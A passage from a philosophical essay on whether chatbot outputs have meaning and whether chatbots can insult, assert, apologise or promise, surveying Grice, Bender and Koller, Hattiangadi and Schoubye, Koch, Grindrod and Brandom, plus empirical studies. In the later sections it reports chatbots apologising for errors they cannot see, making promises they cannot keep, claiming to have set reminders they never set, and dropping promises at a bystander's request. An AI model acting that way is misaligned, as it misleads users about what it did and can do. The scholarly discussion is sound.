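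A defender of the reflection premise can widen it to include everything that goes into a reply. The premise is then true, because a reply depends only on the weights, the system prompt, the conversation and chance, and the first three trace back to people or their texts. But a columnist's insult also has sources outside her. She learned the language from other people, took her opinions partly from what she read, and wrote about this minister because her editor asked her to. If having such sources meant that a speaker performed no communicative act, the columnist wouldn't perform one either.

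### People who answer in kind

Even if a chatbot were rude only to rude users, it would not follow that its replies aren't insults. Tantucci and Culpeper begin from a principle they proposed in 2021, that people feel pressure to match the politeness or impoliteness they receive. Someone who hears "you stupid idiot" is likely to answer "no, you stupid idiot". That answer is still an insult, and a very familiar kind, even though the first speaker provoked it and supplied nearly all its words.

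People don't usually invent their insults either. Tantucci and Culpeper cite a study of face-to-face disputes in religiously aggravated hate crimes, which found that 89.3% of the impolite utterances used conventional formulas. A driver who shouts a familiar phrase at another driver insults him just as much as if he had made it up.

The critic's best answer is that people can choose not to retaliate. As Tantucci and Culpeper note, pointedly declining to return an insult is meaningful because a counter-insult was available. A mirror can't do this, but chatbots often answer abuse with something else, as when Claude Fable 5 objected to the user's tone. Guey and colleagues warn that such replies are "properties of generated text, not claims about internal states", so they don't show that a chatbot chooses anything. But they do show that chatbots don't always return what they receive, so the critic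 can't rely on that claim. The critic has to argue that a person's retort has an intention or an understanding behind it and that a chatbot's doesn't, and that argument would apply equally to an insult that didn't mirror anything the user wrote.

In simpler cases, reflection is a reason to doubt that a communicative act has taken place. An echo that returns the word "idiot" insults nobody, and ELIZA came little closer to insulting anyone, because it handled "an idiot" and "a genius" in the same way. A present-day chatbot may thank a user who calls it a genius, but it may apologise, object or end the conversation if the user calls it an idiot. A critic can object that the chatbot is responding only to patterns in the words and not to what they mean. That may be right, but the objection is about meaning, not reflection, and it would still need an argument if every reply were entirely original.

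## Whether words can have meaning without a speaker who means them

Suppose a user complains about a late parcel and a chatbot replies, "You are a disgrace." Anyone who knows English can say what the sentence means. Whether the chatbot meant it is a separate question, and step 2 of the charge concerns that question because it limits communicative acts to a certain kind of performer. Some philosophers go further than the charge requires and hold that if nobody means the words on the screen, the words themselves mean nothing.

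### What it takes to mean something

Grice explained speaker meaning in 1957 as an intention with several layers. When a host looks pointedly at his watch to get a guest to leave, he means that it is late if he intends all of the following:

1. The guest will come to think that it is late.
2. She will recognise that he intends her to think so.
3. Her recognising this will be part of her reason for thinking so.

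A host who secretly puts the clock forward an hour also wants his guest to think it is late. But his trick works only if she doesn't notice what he is doing, so he lacks the second intention and hasn't meant anything by moving the clock.

A whole community of speakers determines what a word means. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, points out that "crepuscular" means "active during dawn and dusk" even if most English speakers don't know how to use it. One person can't change what a word means, but many people can, as they did when they began to use "beg the question" to mean "raise the question". Word meaning can also differ from speaker meaning. If a neighbour admires a wolfhound and says, "That deerhound is beautiful," she means the wolfhound, but her words refer to a deerhound.

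On a theory in Grice's spirit, words ultimately get their meanings from what speakers use them to mean. This doesn't imply that somebody has to mean something every time the words appear. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, takes from the philosopher Emma Borg the point that people may need intentions to set up a convention but not each time they follow it. Much of the dispute about chatbots is over whether this point is right.

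### The octopus

The recent dispute goes back to a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their example, as retold in Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, a superintelligent octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It may learn to imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly. But it has never been on land and cannot connect the word with coconuts, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what the word means. They think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

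The octopus example fits current chatbots less well than the models of 2020, because the leading chatbots now take in images. It is also about what the octopus knows, and someone can pass on a meaningful message without knowing what it means. If a child who can't read carries a note that says "You are a disgrace", the note means the same as it would if an adult carried it.

In the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, Bender and her colleagues argued that a model's text has no meaning because no communicative intent lies behind it. Green calls this a fallacy, since the lack of an intention shows at most that nobody means anything by the words. To conclude that the text itself has no meaning, one has to show that words need an intention behind them to have even their ordinary meaning.

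### The case for meaninglessness

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the words a language model produces have no literal meaning. Their premises are that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita, who believes she has seen an animal, says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her hearers could not reasonably have understood her that way. They argue that intentions also settle what "he" refers to, and whether "Malik is quite tall"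 compares a boy of 130 centimetres with other five-year-olds or with people in general.

They extend the point to all words. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and any string of them could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, so even the choice of language depends on what the speaker intends. They don't think speakers need to think consciously about any of this. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and she means the animal because the belief that leads her to speak involves the first concept.

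For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye look at how models work:

- Software cuts text into tokens according to how often strings of letters occur, which has little to do with meaning. It gives "bat" the same number and the same vector (a list of numbers) whether the text is about caves or cricket.
- Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors records that they stand for words.
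- Training teaches the model to predict tokens, so if it has implicit beliefs, they are about tokens.
- The software picks each token partly at random, from candidates that need not say the same thing. Sita chooses among different ways of expressing one belief.

On this view, "You are a disgrace" on the user's screen is like an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like writing. It seems meaningful because the reader pretends, often automatically, that a competent speaker wrote it, and so gives it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an ersatz meaning. This pretence can be a good way to gain knowledge, even though no fact about the output makes the reader's interpretation the correct one. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot answers that a bat can, the user will take "bat" to be the animal, because only then is the answer relevant and likely to teach him something.

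### Where the argument is weakest

The claim about the vector for "bat" is true only of the model's first step. Grindrod explains that a present-day model starts with one vector for each token and then repeatedly adjusts it based on the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in a text about caves and a text about cricket. Researchers have also trained small programs to identify grammatical roles, and which words refer to the same thing, from such vectors, although nobody had labeled these features in the model's training texts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a vector that distinguishes two uses of "bat" need not be about animals, because any set of numbers can be interpreted in many ways.

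The blog post *Denotation Without Answerability* objects to this style of argument. A description of neurons firing doesn't mention intentions either, yet people have them, so a description of tokens and vectors can't by itself show that a model has none. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, though, say they are looking for something that explains the model's words the way Sita's concept explains hers. Whether a model contains such a thing seems to be an experimental question.

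The first premise has a more serious problem. Sita's case suggests that when a speaker has an intention, it decides between the meanings that English allows. It doesn't show what happens when there is no intention. The word may then remain ambiguous, but an ambiguous word is not meaningless. Green says the name "Aristotle" is ambiguous in this way in a model's output, where it could refer to the philosopher or to the Greek shipping magnate. Often the rest of the sentence makes one of them much more likely, but sometimes nothing decides between them.

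"You are a disgrace" is less ambiguous than most of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples. "Disgrace" can mean the loss of a good name or a person who deserves to lose it, and only the second meaning makes sense after "You are a". It is unclear whether the sentence calls the user a disgrace to his family or to customers in general, but that is often just as unclear when a person says it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have their general argument that only an intention could make a chatbot's output English. Their opponents have to explain what else could connect that output with the language.

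### Names and the chain of speakers

One proposal is that a chatbot relies on other people's use of words, as human speakers often do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. If Lucy can refer to Peano because other people do, perhaps a chatbot trained on their writing can too.

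Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Lucy refers to Peano, but they say she can only because she defers to others, which requires an intention. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it to refer to the same thing as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would suit a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

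Koch grants that language models have no intentions but argues that the names they use still refer. On Kripke's theory, a name gets its reference when someone first gives it to a person or thing, and then passes from speaker to speaker. Koch thinks Kripke required an intention only to make sure that each new speaker carries on the existing use. People need this intention when they first learn a name, and afterwards they only have to avoid deciding to use it differently. A model's design serves the same purpose, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts use them.

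Green doubts that models use words "in just the same way" as people, because models work with vectors and Koch himself doesn't claim that they can warn anybody or apologise. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that the claim concerns which uses a model continues and leaves open how it continues them. A person who could not apologise could still use a name. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* disagrees with Koch for a different reason, denying that a model's names belong to human chains of communication at all. It still holds that the output can have meaning and be true or false, which its subtitle attributes to "design intention".

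Koch's account explains how a minister's name in a chatbot's reply can refer to the minister. It is less useful for "You are a disgrace", which contains no name. Koch extends the account to words such as "water" and "money", which apply to anything of the same kind as certain standard examples. But "disgrace" doesn't seem to work like that, because people who call someone a disgrace are passing judgement, not comparing that person with a standard example.

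### Uttering English words

Green's argument covers every word in a sentence. It uses Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words as part of a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, but in a way that is sensitive to which word is the noun and which is the verb. The sentence still means that the dog barks, and a listener who knows Swahili can judge it true or false. Dust that settles in the shape of the same letters contains no words, because grammar did not affect how it settled. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings.

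Koch has two objections. Austin wrote that the speaker must utter the words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, and Koch takes this to require an intention, because otherwise someone whose cough sounded like "go" would have uttered the word. Koch also imagines making up the name "Buguhajorishka" when, by coincidence, a person of that name exists. Green's argument seems to imply that Koch would be referring to that person, which is clearly false.

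The made-up name shows that grammar isn't enough. But a chatbot gets the word "disgrace" from millions of English texts rather than making it up, and Green could add that words must come from such a source. The objection about intention is harder for Koch to press. If a model's design can replace the intention to keep a name's reference, it is hard to see why it can't also replace the intention to write English, since developers build chatbots to write in English and other human languages. Green's argument therefore seems to work if it borrows from Koch's, though it then loses some of the simplicity that Green claims for it.

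### Inheriting a language

Grindrod thinks many philosophers have applied the wrong theories to language models. They ask whether a model meets the conditions for having meaningful mental states, then draw conclusions about its words. Grindrod instead applies two theories of word meaning directly to the model's words.

Gareth Evans held that a community keeps up a shared practice with each name. Some people, the producers, deal with the named person directly and can add to what the community knows. Others, the consumers, only draw on what the producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" and can still use it perfectly well. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. This keeps part of the point of the octopus example, because models depend on people who have dealt with the things themselves. Evans also required speakers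 to intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this condition.

In the other theory, Ruth Millikan compares words to features that survive because they do something useful. Speakers keep using a word, and hearers keep responding to it, because both benefit, and this history gives the word its function. A particular use of the word can have that function without fulfilling it, as long as the word's past usefulness helps to explain why it has appeared again. Past usefulness doesn't help to explain the ant's trail, but according to Grindrod it does help to explain a model's words, because training makes the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people have found those words worth using.

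People have long used "You are a disgrace" to tell others how badly they have behaved, and they keep using it because hearers understand it. If a model has learned when people write this sentence, and produces it in an angry exchange about a parcel, its use of the sentence is part of the same history. On Millikan's theory, the sentence then has its ordinary meaning, even if the model doesn't disapprove of anything.

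The theory has trouble with very simple programs. A program that chooses each word based only on the previous one also derives its output from what people have written. Grindrod replies that such a program analyzes usage too shallowly for the function of the words to explain what it prints. But shallowness comes in degrees, and it would be strange if "disgrace" counted as an English word only when the program printing it was sophisticated enough.

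Grindrod also admits that words such as "that" need more work, because most theories that don't appeal to intentions rely on pointing or on shared surroundings. "You" is easier, at least in a private chat, because in English it refers to whoever is being addressed, and only one person receives the reply.

### Theories of meaning made for people

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) question whether the conditions people meet when they mean something should apply to machines. They imagine a bank whose AI system, SmartCredit, gives a customer, Lucie, a score of 550. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her about 150,000 connections between artificial neurons, but that wouldn't answer her question. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for the answer there to searching a coin's atoms for its value. They think meaning depends on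 a system's surroundings and history, just as a coin's value depends on what people do with it.

Kripke and others had already explained meaning in this way, but they were writing about people. Cappelen and Dever want to keep the general pattern of these theories and remove whatever is peculiar to human beings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote one result, that a system can denote the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. They object that many people are called Muhammad. On this account, if a famous boxer is the main source of the name in the training texts, a bank's chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

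This is a good objection to the principle, which also does little to explain "disgrace", since that word has no single source. The broader proposal does better. The user wrote in English, the company presents the chatbot as answering in English, and everyone involved treats the reply as English. Those facts about a practice don't depend on what goes on inside the model. But someone who thinks intention is essential to meaning will say that Cappelen and Dever have removed what they were supposed to explain.

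On another view, a word's meaning comes from its role in reasoning. Someone means *and* by "and" if they infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer each of them from "A and B". A model that follows the same rules would mean it too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the on and off states of switches in an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern. They hold that the rules give the meaning of "and" only if A and B are already statements, and they have argued that a model's outputs aren't.

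"Disgrace" has a much richer role. If someone is a disgrace, he has done something shameful, others may reproach him for it, and he ought to be sorry. A chatbot can draw all these conclusions, and it is hard to imagine a circuit doing so by accident. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still say that even a rich structure has many possible interpretations. That may be true, but the structure of a human brain has many possible interpretations too, so they need something besides structure to explain how Sita's concepts get their meaning.

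### Libraries, photocopies and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). It fits the reflection premise well, since books contain meaning that their authors put there. But models also produce sentences that no author has written, which poses an obvious problem for the view. Lederman and Mahowald argue that new text can still derive its meaning from old text, starting with very simple models that choose each word based on the few words before it.

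Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning because the copier preserves what Carson meant, and that a language model preserves no such meaning. If people had written exactly the same strings of words but meant wildly different things by them, training would have produced the same model, with the same outputs, so the model isn't sensitive to meaning.

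But a photocopier isn't sensitive to meaning either. It would make the same copy of *Silent Spring* whatever Carson's words meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the copy is meaningful. So the thought experiment can't show that a model's output has no meaning. At most it shows that the output would have meant something else if people had meant something else by those words.

They can still say that a copier keeps a text whole, whereas a model breaks texts up and recombines the pieces. But recombining doesn't seem to destroy meaning. A toy might have three wheels that players spin to make a sentence, with "You are" and "They are" on the first, "a" and "no" on the second, and "disgrace" and "genius" on the third. If a player spins "You are a disgrace", the result is an English sentence with its usual meaning, although the manufacturer intended only the separate words and nobody meant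 the sentence.

New names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a stray cat, and the chatbot suggests calling her Pemberton and then uses that name for her. The name can't have inherited this reference from the training texts, because nobody had used it for her before. A defender of bibliotechnism could answer that a description such as "the cat in your photograph" fixes the reference, and that the words in the description inherit their meaning from the training texts. Lederman and Mahowald think that such replies make bibliotechnism too complicated to be appealing, and that supposing the model has beliefs, desires and intentions is simpler and predicts more. On theories that attribute such states to a thing when they best explain its behaviour, a model's use of new names is therefore evidence that it has them.

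The library view can easily explain "You are a disgrace" because the sentence contains no new name. A chatbot that made up an insulting nickname for a minister and kept using it would be harder to explain on this view.

### The sentence and the charge

The chatbot's reply can therefore mean that the user is a disgrace even if nobody means it. The people who wrote the training texts had never heard of this user, the developers never saw the reply, and the chatbot may have no intentions of the kind Grice describes. The words are still English, because the chatbot learned them from English texts, its developers built it to write English, and it produced them in an exchange where they serve their usual function.

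A critic who says that a chatbot's words have no meaning needs Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise, but their examples support only the weaker claim that speakers' intentions help to choose between meanings. Their view also creates a problem for critics, who often point out that chatbots say false things, because meaningless output can be false only on a reader's interpretation. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, their argument supports only the falsehood reading, not the claim of a category mistake, because it relies on how engineers split text and train models, and engineers could do both differently.

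The charge of a category mistake is stronger against "The chatbot meant it." Koch argues only about what words refer to, and Green takes no position on whether machines perform communicative acts. Neither tries to show that a chatbot wants a user to recognise what it intends. A critic can also point out that a user makes a real mistake if he reasons that, because the sentence means he is a disgrace, the chatbot must mean that he is. A sentence in a phrase book also has a meaning, but the book's author isn't using it to tell the reader anything.

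But exposing this mistake doesn't show that chatbots never mean what they write, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Grice's three conditions cover what a speaker must intend but not what kind of thing the speaker must be, so a chatbot that met them would mean something by its words. If a chatbot doesn't meet them, "The chatbot meant it" is false, and the critic needs another reason to call the sentence a category mistake.

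Even if words can have meaning without a speaker who means them, whether a chatbot can insult someone depends on what an insult requires. If insulting someone requires meaning something by the words, a critic can accept that "You are a disgrace" is a meaningful sentence and still deny that the chatbot insulted the user. But if it is enough to address words with that meaning to someone, a critic who accepts that the sentence is meaningful has already granted most of what the user needs to claim he was insulted.

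## Whether a chatbot can assert, apologise or promise

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a museum opens at ten, and she arrives to find it shut until noon. When she complains, the chatbot replies, "I'm sorry. I promise to remind you of the right time tomorrow morning." According to step 2 of the charge, only a certain kind of performer can assert, apologise or promise, so the chatbot may have done none of these things. But an assertion seems to require beliefs, an apology someone who can take the blame, and a promise the power to act later, so a chatbot could meet one of these requirements and fail another.

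### What an assertion asks of the speaker

Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne set out the case that chatbots can assert things in *Chatting with Bots*. Developers train chatbots to be informative, and people keep using them partly for that reason. Chatbots also seem to do different things with the same sentence. If "The museum opens at ten" is false, it is an error in an answer to a question but not in a short story. The natural explanation is that only the answer is an assertion. If the user challenges the answer, a good chatbot will defend it, explain it or take it back, as people expect of anyone who asserts something.

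Most objections concern the mental capacities that speech acts require. Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that the concept of assertion is "tied to the notion of deciding to say something" that may or may not match what one believes. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites Reto Gubelmann's 2024 paper as a general argument against speech acts by language models. Gubelmann holds that models lack the necessary intentions and have no interests of their own. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that models cannot learn causal relations, that thinking about other minds is a kind of causal thinking, and that speech acts require thinking about other minds. Gubelmann's title includes the words "For Now", and Tiehen's first premise is about what models can learn. Both arguments could fail for a later model, so they support the view that saying a model asserts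 something is false rather than a category mistake.

Williams and Bayne report that researchers found a direction in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along that direction, the models treated false statements as true. This is at least a little like having a belief. The evidence that models understand other minds was weaker. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models could reason about what people think, but small changes to a problem often made them fail.

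In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) look instead at the social side of assertion. They require that a speaker's sentences have the function of describing how things are. A model fresh from pre-training fails this test, but one that developers have trained further to be correct may pass it. They also require that other speakers can sanction the speaker. For this, hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users learn how far to trust a chatbot, and post-training adjusts some chatbots to people's judgements of their replies. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for current chatbots. To have interests, a chatbot would probably have to be conscious or care about something.

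They defend this last condition with an imaginary thermometer. It has a button for reporting wrong readings, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their reports, yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything. The example shows that the thermometer lacks something assertion requires, but not that the missing thing is interests. The thermometer also can't explain a reading or answer questions about it, and a chatbot can do both. Besides, a hermit who has nothing to gain from anyone's good opinion can still assert something, for example by telling a walker that the bridge is down.

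Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks chatbots lack the respect that assertion requires. Almotahari reserves "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge when a conversation goes as it should. The speaker gives her word, and the hearer can rely on it because she is trying to get things right for him. This takes "discursive respect", a disposition to give the hearer's purpose its proper weight and to act accordingly. If present models can't have that respect, they can't cooperate in a conversation, and so they can't assert.

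Almotahari argues that chatbots can't have respect for their users, because users don't owe them respect. In a joint undertaking, someone who receives respect owes it in return. If I ask a lost stranger at a station whether he needs help, then wish him luck and leave while he is explaining, I have treated him badly. But a user can close the window while a chatbot is still writing without treating anyone badly.

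This argument confuses a steady tendency to tell the user what she needs to know with a capacity to suffer from rudeness. The example of the closed window shows only that chatbots lack the capacity to suffer. Almotahari can answer that the tendency isn't respect unless it creates an obligation. But then we need a further reason to think that a hearer can learn from a helpful speaker in the ordinary way only if rudeness could hurt that speaker.

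Williams and Bayne take a middle position. They think chatbots are proto-asserters, like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today. The toddler only partly understands her words, and has only a rough idea of what other people know and of the rules for making claims. Chatbots probably understand many words better than she does and follow the rules more closely, but Williams and Bayne still find it plausible that toddlers are nearer to full assertion overall. They reject the idea that a chatbot merely asserts things on someone else's behalf. An eight-year-old does that when her father sends her to the shop to ask for flour, but nobody at the company decided that the chatbot would say the museum opens at ten.

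Green and Michel argued in 2022 that an utterance can't be partly a speech act, since asserting and promising are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". They may be right about the act even if the abilities behind it come in degrees. A child can be partway to knowing how to walk, but on any given occasion she either walked across the room or didn't. So the middle position doesn't settle whether the chatbot asserted that the museum opens at ten. It does count against the anomaly reading, because it puts the chatbot partway to being able to assert, whereas the number two isn't partway to having a colour.

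### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", even though the two halves can both be true, since it can rain without my knowing. By asserting that it is raining, I present myself as believing it, and then I say that I don't. Someone who knew only which sentences can be true would see nothing wrong. Moore's paradox is therefore a way to test whether language models take account of what an assertion requires of a speaker.

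Zheng, Cao and colleagues reported the first such test in *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026). They tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They picked 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates that a language model had generated, and gave each one three endings: "but I don't believe that" (Moore's kind of sentence), "but that's okay" (harmless) and "but it isn't" (a contradiction). The models had to imagine that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence and answer whether it made sense. Overall, they accepted Moore's kind of sentence less often than the harmless one and more often than the contradiction, which is also how people rank them. Claude Haiku was the exception when it reasoned step by step before answering.

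When Zheng and colleagues reworded the sentences, each family of models still accepted them no more often than the originals. This is some evidence that the models weren't simply relying on memorised claims by philosophers that such sentences are odd. They then kept the wording but had the speaker read the sentence aloud instead of asserting it. A teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The remark makes sense here because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to believing it.

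| Change in how often models accept the sentence in the classroom, in percentage points | With step-by-step reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Robin reads the worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| Robin reads the worksheet and adds "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| Robin says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The large rise came only where Robin was reading the first half aloud, so most of the models were responding to the difference between asserting and reading. If the classroom had made the models more tolerant in general, all three rows would have risen together.

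Zheng and colleagues also asked how the models reached these judgements. A hearer who reasons about the speaker should follow this rule:

L(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × S(sentence | situation)

Here S is the chance that a speaker in a given situation would say the sentence, P is how likely the situation was before the hearer heard it, and L is how likely the hearer should find the situation afterwards. If S is zero for a situation, L must be zero too. The researchers had the models rate S and L separately, for 12 situations and 50 of the statements. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true but still believes it is false, like someone who has read the safety report on a glass walkway and can't believe it will hold. Most of the models predicted that Robin would assert what she believed, against her evidence, and would not say Moore's sentence. Yet when given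 Moore's sentence, many of the same models rated this as a situation Robin might be in.

The models made this kind of error in 2% to 34% of the possible cases, depending on the model family, and in 27% to 58% when they reasoned step by step. In their written reasoning, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a learned rule about such sentences rather than working out what a speaker would do, though they warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

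The results weaken the objection that chatbots don't know what assertion involves. They don't show that chatbots make assertions, because the speaker was always Robin, not a chatbot. A chess commentator can know all the rules without playing the game. The inconsistency doesn't show that chatbots can't make assertions either, since people might also give inconsistent ratings, and few could say which rule they follow.

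### Sorry without remorse

An apology requires more than a true statement about a mistake. In *Chatbot apologies*, P. D. Magnus, Alessandra Buccella and Jason D'Cruz compare chatbots' apologies with the weightiest kind, which the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. Smith lists twelve features of it, including getting the facts right, accepting the blame, naming the principle that was broken, committing to do better and feeling sorry. The three philosophers call the other extreme a rote apology, such as a recording that apologises to callers for keeping them on hold, and they think chatbots can offer nothing better.

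Smith treats the list as an ideal, so an apology can fall well short of it and still be an apology. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz therefore add arguments of their own, including one about the word "I". Someone who hears an angry person say "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry, and doesn't come to believe "I am angry" by repeating the words. Similarly, a chatbot that has learned to write "I was wrong" from other people's apologies doesn't thereby believe anything about itself. They are right, but this shows only that copying isn't enough. A chatbot that compares its earlier answer with the museum's website and finds the error has a better basis for "I was wrong" than other people's apologies.

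They also argue that an apology is a way of repairing a relationship, which requires both sides to be moral agents who can intend to change. Many chatbots retain nothing from a conversation after it ends, and they tend to apologise whenever someone complains, even if the complaint is unfair. In October 2024, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry to hear that and wanted to help make things right, although nothing in the conversation showed what the answer had been or whether it was wrong.

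Some of this depends on how engineers build a chatbot. The three philosophers expect that later chatbots may apologise only for real mistakes, and may give credible signs that they won't repeat them. They would still deny that such a chatbot had a change of heart. But people also apologise without a change of heart, and by Austin's reasoning about insincere congratulations, they have still apologised. *Chatbot apologies* makes a good case that a chatbot's apology is worth little to anyone with a serious grievance. It is less convincing as an argument that "the chatbot apologised" is false, since the recording also offers an apology of sorts. The bank is apologising through the recording, though, and it is harder to say who is apologising when a chatbot writes words that nobody at the company chose.

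### Promises that nothing can keep

John Searle, a student of Austin's, pointed out that a promise presupposes that the speaker can do what she promises. A typical chatbot runs only when a user writes to it, so if it promises to remind someone of something tomorrow morning, it may have no way to do so. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a promise an empty commitment. Unlike a broken promise, it fails as soon as it is made, and anyone who knows how the operator has set up the chatbot can tell.

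The researchers gave four modest-sized open models 293 requests to do something later. When the models had no tools and no information about their own set-up, 45.9% of their replies failed. Most of the failed replies contained an empty promise, and in the rest the model claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as setting a reminder. The program that scored the replies was too strict, but even with the most lenient correction the figure is 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a leading commercial model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies, because it usually told users that it couldn't do what they asked. However, it was also the study's judge, so it scored its own replies.

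When Tang and colleagues gave the smaller models a scheduling tool, the failure rate fell to 14.8%. The models could then make promises they were able to keep by using the tool, but they didn't use it for 7.6% of the promises that depended on it. This is a difficulty for the view that a chatbot is the wrong kind of thing to make promises. By Searle's condition, the same model can't promise a reminder without the scheduler but may be able to with it, and an operator can add or remove the scheduler without changing the model.

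Besides ability, promising requires recognising who can cancel the promise. A promise to Alice is owed to Alice, so a passing colleague can't cancel it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether models recognise this. They scripted 1,440 episodes in a workplace chat where an assistant has promised someone to do something, such as booking a room once an agenda is final. In most episodes, either the person who was promised or a colleague, manager or bot then tries to cancel the promise. Without instructions about who may cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague directly told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B tended to make the opposite mistake. In 69% of runs, it did what it had promised even though the person it had promised had cancelled. A paragraph of instructions got the two larger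 models to check with that person first, but it did not correct the smaller model's mistake.

The better models can follow the rules of promising once somebody states them, but following the rules isn't the same as owing anything. A bank's software tracks debts and owes nothing itself. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund, the shop is obviously the one that owes it. If a general-purpose chatbot promises to remind a user about a museum, nobody is so obviously responsible. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that assertions, promises and orders always create commitments, and that treating the chatbot as someone's proxy doesn't settle who bears them. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, extends the worry to email. Someone who receives a promise or a job offer can no longer be sure that a person wrote it, so it is unclear whether anyone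 has promised or offered anything.

### Commitment as a place among people

Fenoglio holds that only people bear these commitments. This is the strongest current form of the category-mistake charge, because it doesn't depend on finding something missing inside the machine. Fenoglio builds on Brandom, who compares conversation to a game in which everyone keeps score. When a guide says that the museum opens at ten, her listeners note that she is now committed to this and to what follows from it, such as that they can get in at half past ten. They also note whether she is entitled to say it, perhaps because she has read the sign. On this view, understanding her means being able to keep this score.

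*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies the same idea to overconfident writing by language models. When a model's claim goes beyond the evidence, a reader may draw further conclusions from it, and nobody will ever hold the model accountable for those conclusions.

On Fenoglio's account, three conditions set a person's conversation with a language model apart from one between people:

1. Only the people who receive the model's words decide whether they are correct.
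2. Only people bear the commitments and answer for the consequences.
3. The words count for something only if people take them up.

Fenoglio says that more capable models make these conditions easier to forget but don't change them. Some experiments suggest that models can report on their own internal states, though not reliably. In one, a researcher planted a concept in a model's activity and checked whether its reports about itself changed. Fenoglio accepts such findings but denies that these reports are commitments, because nobody can make the model worse off by withdrawing its entitlement.

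Fenoglio concludes that people who treat understanding as an inner property of a system make the category mistake Ryle described. They look inside the machine for something that consists in having a position among people, as Ryle's visitor to Oxford looked for the university among its buildings. Drawing on Wittgenstein and Kripke, Fenoglio also argues that a machine can print all the right sums without following the rule of addition, because nothing about an isolated system determines what would count as a mistake.

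This is a good argument against looking for commitments inside a machine, but on Brandom's view a person's commitments aren't inside her either. Someone who says that the chatbot promised a reminder needn't be talking about its insides, any more than she would be if she said the same of a guide. She may be treating the chatbot as a participant. If that is wrong, it is because the chatbot doesn't have the position she gives it, which looks more like mistaking a spectator for the referee than like a category mistake. A chatbot isn't an isolated system either, since users and developers correct it all the time and some of the corrections change how it behaves.

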